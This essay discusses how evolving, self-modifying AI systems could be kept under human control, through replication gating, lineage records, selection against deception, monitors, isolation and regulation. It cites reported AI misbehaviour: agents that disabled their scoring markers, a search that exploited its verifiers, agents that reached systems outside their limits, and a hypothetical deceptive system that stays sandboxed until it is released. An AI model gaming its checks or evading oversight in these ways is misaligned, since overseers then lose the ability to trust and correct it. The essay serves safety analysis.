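Fixed components can limit an evolving agent in the same way. An agent with no means of reaching a network can't send email, and we can know this without predicting its behaviour. That matters because no general method can predict what every program will do, as with universal cellular automata. The guarantee covers whatever the agent evolves into, as long as it can't change the fixed components. It doesn't cover harm through the channels that remain open, such as false statements in the text that people read.

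For those harms, the developer has to rely on tests. She should compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor, because a rule that lets each update lose two percentage points allows a loss of 40 points over 20 updates. A version that passes all 160 tests could still have a true failure rate of almost 2%.

An evolutionary search also gives a test many chances to fail. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe candidates. If the search proposes 100 unsafe candidates, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%. A second test with the same error rate would reduce this to about 22% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, but the two tests may share blind spots. Like Ofria's filter in Avida, they could also favour systems that are unsafe only in ways the tests don't detect.

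In the few cases where researchers have tried repair, it has partly worked. When Shao and colleagues gave one of the Absolute Zero models extra safety training, its safe answers on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, which recovered almost three quarters of the loss. Restoring the original model would have recovered all of it, but also discarded everything the model had since learned about mathematics and programming. Neither method can bring back an email that an agent has deleted or, in an example from Gong and colleagues, stop a power failure already spreading through a grid.

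Shao and colleagues recommend permanent logs, saved versions and a reliable way to roll back, but they did not test this combination. Gong and colleagues also present their controls as proposals. To test such controls, researchers would have to let an agent change itself over hundreds of rounds, block every update that failed its tests, and then look for harms that those tests had missed.

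## What could keep an evolving system under human control?

Repeated testing and rollback act on one version of a system at a time. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also want to control the process that produces the versions. Evolution needs copying, variation, heredity and selection, and it stops if any of them stops, so people can intervene at four points. In the abstract of their April 2026 article, which The Living Library reproduces, they name three kinds of intervention: gating replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that they don't favor deception and loss of control. Other researchers have proposed technical limits on what an evolving system can try, edit or reach.

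### Who may make copies

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research recommends above all that people keep "absolute and complete" central control over AI reproduction. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a person would have to approve every deployment and every step an AI takes to host itself on a computer. Licences and staged releases would support this rule.

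The evidence for controlling copying comes mostly from livestock breeding. Removing something that already breeds freely is much harder than controlling its breeding from the start. Boudry points out in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. Nobody has tested an approval system against AI that can copy itself and has a reason to.

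Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, described a version for physical robots. The robots would evolve, but only a central facility could build their offspring, from printed parts and stored components such as batteries. Its staff could test each new robot, limit daily production, and halt evolution by shutting the facility down. If the facility can build ten robots a day, at most 3,650 appear in a year, however the robots evolve. To stop robots from reproducing elsewhere, people could also control the supply of an ingredient that every robot needs.

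Software has no such bottleneck, since an agent with a stolen password could start copies of itself on rented machines within minutes. But software still depends on people for computers and electricity. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human help. That is a good reason to doubt that programs that copy themselves could replace people by copying alone, but they could do a lot of damage while they still depended on people.

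Approval can also fail because of the people who give it. Eiben and colleagues suggest that robots might evolve big eyes or pleasant sounds, because people would give such robots extra energy, let them breed, or hesitate to switch them off. The robots wouldn't need to intend this. A popular software agent could benefit in the same way. People who have already downloaded an open-weight model can also ignore an approval rule, so gating is most useful before release. Imperfect gating can still contain an escape if people remove every variant faster than it spreads, but few developers would want to rely on that.

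### Records of descent

Developers often change a language model by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights, or by merging the weights of several models. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other lineages. To control heredity, they want developers to record where adapters and merges came from and to review them.

Suppose a company finds a hidden trigger in adapter A. Someone has already merged A into model B, and someone else has fine-tuned B to make C. If the company has a record of descent, it can find B and C and withdraw them. Otherwise, it has to test every model that might be related, and the tests may not reveal the trigger.

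Rana and Singh would extend the records to system prompts, memories, tool libraries, reward models and deployment settings. There is some evidence that keeping records helps. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive kept every modification, which allowed the researchers to find the agent that had disabled its markers. For robots, Eiben and colleagues point out that the genotype is a file, so staff could inspect it and destroy it before building the robot.

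Inspection works less well when the genotype is a table of 128 bits or a billion weights, because reading it doesn't reveal what the system will do. Sheth and colleagues add that in open-ended systems small early changes can have cascading effects, which makes it hard to trace a behaviour to its cause even with good logs. Records help control a system only if someone acts on them, and people can remove them. People can also train a new model on an old one's output, which may pass on a trait without copying any file.

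### Making deception costly

The third proposal is to select against deception. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want developers to test for it routinely, so that deceptive variants leave fewer copies. This works only for deception the tests detect, and testing can favour organisms that conceal the trait being tested for, as happened in Avida.

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models AI systems that design their own successors. People can't choose which successors a system proposes, but they decide how much computing power each system's descendants get, and this allocation is the system's fitness. In the model, if deceiving the human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real capability, evolution selects for both deception and capability.

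In a simple example, version A has a capability of 8 and doesn't deceive anyone, so people rate it 8. Version B has a capability of 7, but deception adds 3 to its rating, for a total of 10. If people allocate computing power in proportion to ratings and offspring resemble their parents, B's lineage grows 25% faster than A's in each round, and its size relative to A's increases about ninefold in ten rounds. If people allocated computing power by capability alone, A's lineage would instead grow almost fourfold relative to B's over the same period. The ratings would most favor a lineage that was both very capable and very deceptive.

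Harris therefore suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. This protects against flattery and false reports, but AlphaEvolve exploited its verifiers even though they were objective. Replacing a human evaluator with a program removes one kind of loophole and may leave another, so the choice depends on which loophole the developer can close more reliably.

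An objective test of the present version is also weak evidence about its successors. Harris measures long-term success by a "lineage exponent", roughly the average factor by which a program's line of descendants multiplies per generation. Suppose program P has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Q and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. P has more offspring after one round, but after ten rounds it has 4 descendants and Q has 1,024. Someone who approves a version for reproduction is therefore also choosing the successors it will design, which she hasn't seen.

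Fitness doesn't always rise in the model. Harris proves that it approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, whose descendants never change. Even then, the result may be terrible for people if the possible harm has no limit. Suppose 99% of the programs at maximum fitness each benefit people by 100 units, and the other 1% each cause a loss of a million units. The average program at maximum fitness then causes a net loss of 9,901 units. The model leaves out communication between AIs and the possibility that they adapt to how people behave, both of which could make control harder.

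### Human judgement and its limits

No objective test exists for some qualities, such as whether a result is interesting or cruel. Sheth and colleagues propose that people decide which results an open-ended system may build on. Picbreeder, a website launched in 2007, shows that human selection can steer a search with no fixed goal. Visitors chose the evolved pictures they liked and bred new ones from them, eventually finding images that resembled cars, skulls and butterflies. But programs are harder to judge at a glance than pictures, because their important faults may appear only after months of use.

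Reviewing everything also takes too long. At ten minutes each, 10,000 candidate programs would take one reviewer about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. Sheth and colleagues suggest using lightweight automatic monitors that pass only suspicious cases to more capable supervisors. If the monitors flag 2% of the candidates, the reviewer would need only about 33 hours. The monitors then become the weak point, because no person will see a dangerous candidate that they fail to flag.

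### Limits on what the search tries

Other measures limit variation. Many open-ended searches reward candidates for differing from earlier ones, which can encourage dangerous behaviour. For example, a search could reward a robot for throwing objects at people because earlier robots stacked boxes. Sheth and colleagues propose rewarding novelty only within a set distance of behaviours that people know to be safe. They also suggest a complexity budget, which would limit how much each result may differ from the last so that reviewers can keep up.

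These proposals come without test results, and their effect depends on details such as whether the list of safe behaviours can grow. Suppose a new behaviour may lie at most one unit from a known safe one. If the system adds each accepted behaviour to the list, twenty steps can take it twenty units from where it started. If the list stays fixed, the search stays within one unit of it but can't find anything very new. A middle course is to let only people extend the list, but that again requires human review. Distance is also hard to define in language tasks, since adding "not" to an instruction changes one word and reverses its meaning.

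A developer can also hold out some tests, so that their examples never affect the fitness score. When the Santa Fe researchers tested their evolved rules on larger rings, they learned that most had not found a general method, which the training score couldn't show. But if developers use a held-out test to choose between candidates, it becomes part of selection. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true success rate of 80%, and each takes a 100-question test. If their errors are independent, the luckiest will score about 90% on average. On a fresh set of questions, that candidate would score about 80%. So developers need to replace held-out tests regularly, and the people who run the tests should feed few details back into the search.

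### Parts that the system cannot edit

A designer can also place a component outside the evolving system's reach, such as the language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine or the function that calculated its scores. This limits variation and protects the selection rule. But a fixed component can still fail if the system can change the information it receives. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the fixed scoring function failed because it relied on log markers written by code that the agents could change.

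Building a rule into each individual is riskier. Nick Bostrom had suggested instilling safe goals in an AI, which he called value loading, and Eiben and colleagues consider using this to make robots that don't want to reproduce on their own. They warn that because evolution changes individuals' features, every new robot would have to be checked to make sure it still had the goal. Even an unchanged rule may stop working. For example, a robot might have a permanent instruction to stop when an obstacle is less than a metre away. If evolution alters its sensor so that it reports two metres when the true distance is half a metre, the robot will keep driving even though the instruction is intact.

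### Ray's reserve on the internet

Isolation limits what a system can affect, so it is meant to work even when the other measures fail. Tom Ray's plans for Tierra provide an example of a strong argument for it. In the mid-1990s, when he worked at the same institute near Kyoto as de Garis, he proposed a nature reserve for digital organisms that would extend across the internet. Volunteers would run Tierra on their computers using only spare processor time, and the organisms could move between machines. Since most people use their computers by day, the organisms might evolve to follow the night around the world. Ray hoped that this large, changing environment would set off a burst of complexity like the one in which most major animal groups appeared more than 500 million years ago. People could then collect promising organisms and breed them into useful software.

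Ray could tell people worried about computer viruses that Tierra's organisms were written for an imaginary processor, so outside the Tierra program they were only data. Mutation could produce any sequence of Tierra's instructions, but none of those instructions gave access to the host's files. This safeguard is much stronger than watching the organisms closely, because it doesn't depend on predicting what will evolve. But it assumes that the program simulating the processor has no flaw an organism could exploit.

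Ray and Joseph Hart ran networked experiments in the late 1990s. They wrote an ancestor program with specialised parts, including some that gathered information about other machines, and found that evolution could preserve this division of labour. The hoped-for burst of complexity didn't follow, and the reserve never became the worldwide wilderness Ray had imagined. No escape was reported, but this is weak evidence that the barrier was strong, because the organisms were simple and never tested it.

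Ray's argument doesn't apply to an agent that writes Python or operates a web browser, because real computers carry out its instructions. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems outside their intended limits. This wasn't evolution, because there was no population of copies inheriting traits and competing to spread, but it means that developers can't rely on isolation alone. *Evolving AI* (2026) raises the possibility that a deceptive system might stay in its sandbox until people conclude that it is safe and release it. Isolation limits the harm a system can do during testing, but the decision to release it still depends on the tests.

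### An evolvability risk assessment

A regulator has to know which systems need these measures before choosing among them. In July 2026 Rana and Singh proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" to check whether an AI model and the software around it together contain a working evolutionary loop. The table applies the assessment's five properties to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents rewrite their own code and people set the benchmarks.

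| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|
| Replicates or starts new instances by itself | No, the outer program makes every copy |
| Passes on prompts, memories, tools or code | Yes, children inherit their parent's code |
| Produces variation | Yes, agents rewrite their own programs |
| Faces selection pressures | Yes, scores affect which agents become parents |
| Has access to its surroundings | Limited, agents run commands inside a sandbox |

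The system evolves, but people control its copying. If someone gave the agents an account with a cloud provider and permission to start new machines, the first and last answers would change, but the other three would not. The language model and its results on any test of ability would also stay the same. This supports Rana and Singh's view that an assessment must cover the whole system.

They would then make release depend on several conditions. Agents must not obtain cloud resources or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant must run in a sandbox and carry a signature that the developer can revoke. Independent logs must record risky tool calls, and tests set in advance must show that the agent still accepts shutdown and correction in unfamiliar situations. The Darwin Gödel Machine, as Zhang and colleagues ran it, meets the conditions on cloud resources and deployment, and it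 used a sandbox. The markers in its experiment on invented tool calls would not count as independent logs, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe signed variants or shutdown tests. It would not pass as it stands, which seems reasonable for a research system that nobody meant to release.

Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but they give no numbers and report no trial of the assessment, which makes borderline cases hard to decide. The customer-service agent that learned to give unreasonable refunds also stored its experience, varied its replies and responded to ratings. It would get the same answers as the Darwin Gödel Machine on the first four properties, although it was a single agent with a growing memory. Measuring how many new copies each running copy starts, on average, without human approval would help to separate such cases. That number is zero in both of these systems.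 If it stayed above one, the population would be growing by itself. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derive three risk indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems, an approach that could supply more measures of this kind.

### What existing rules cover

Rana and Singh note that many governance frameworks focus on intended use, capability, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. They cite the European Union's AI Act and a voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. They consider these frameworks still necessary, but not enough on their own to detect when a deployed system has turned into a population of persistent variants under selection.

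A recital in the AI Act lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks that need attention, but recitals only explain the law and create no duties. The Act's binding duty is broader and requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice published for these companies in 2025 includes loss of control among those risks. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control.

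The AI Act also has a rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release, though the rule doesn't apply yet. A substantial modification will require a new assessment, but changes the provider specified in advance won't count as substantial. This suits a system that adjusts a few known settings. But the provider of an evolving agent would have to repeat the assessment constantly or describe the permitted changes so broadly that the description meant little.

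Companies' own frameworks come closer to addressing evolving systems. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds for AI self-improvement and lists autonomous replication and adaptation as an area for research. But the thresholds depend mainly on what a model can do, so an agent could evolve its tools and memories around a weaker model without reaching one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, covers assessing loss-of-control risk only as a research topic. None of these rules specifically requires a person's approval before an AI copies itself, or a record of which earlier versions a self-modifying system came from.

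### Acting before the evidence is in

Müller and colleagues base their precautionary case for acting now on the 1992 Rio Declaration's principle that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They add that nobody can be confident about the timing, because companies develop AI in secret and each advance may speed up the next.

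Boudry argues, on the other side, that developers already have the control they need. According to The Brighter Side of News, even the April article concedes that self-improving systems mostly run in sandboxes under human oversight and that known agents can't fully replicate themselves. There may also be more time than the warnings suggest. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most autonomous self-improvement loops quickly stop making progress. However, a stalled loop may start making progress again when its developer installs a better language model.

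The proposals differ greatly in how much of a burden they would impose. A developer who runs an evolutionary search usually keeps its earlier versions anyway, and requiring a person to approve any copy outside the laboratory would rarely delay the work. A rule requiring companies to control copying would add little work if Boudry is right that they already do, and it is needed if he is wrong. Central control over every adapter and merge of an open-weight model would be much more burdensome. It would affect thousands of people whose changes are harmless, and those with bad intentions could ignore it. The case for central control depends on how likely uncontrolled evolution is, and neither side has an estimate.
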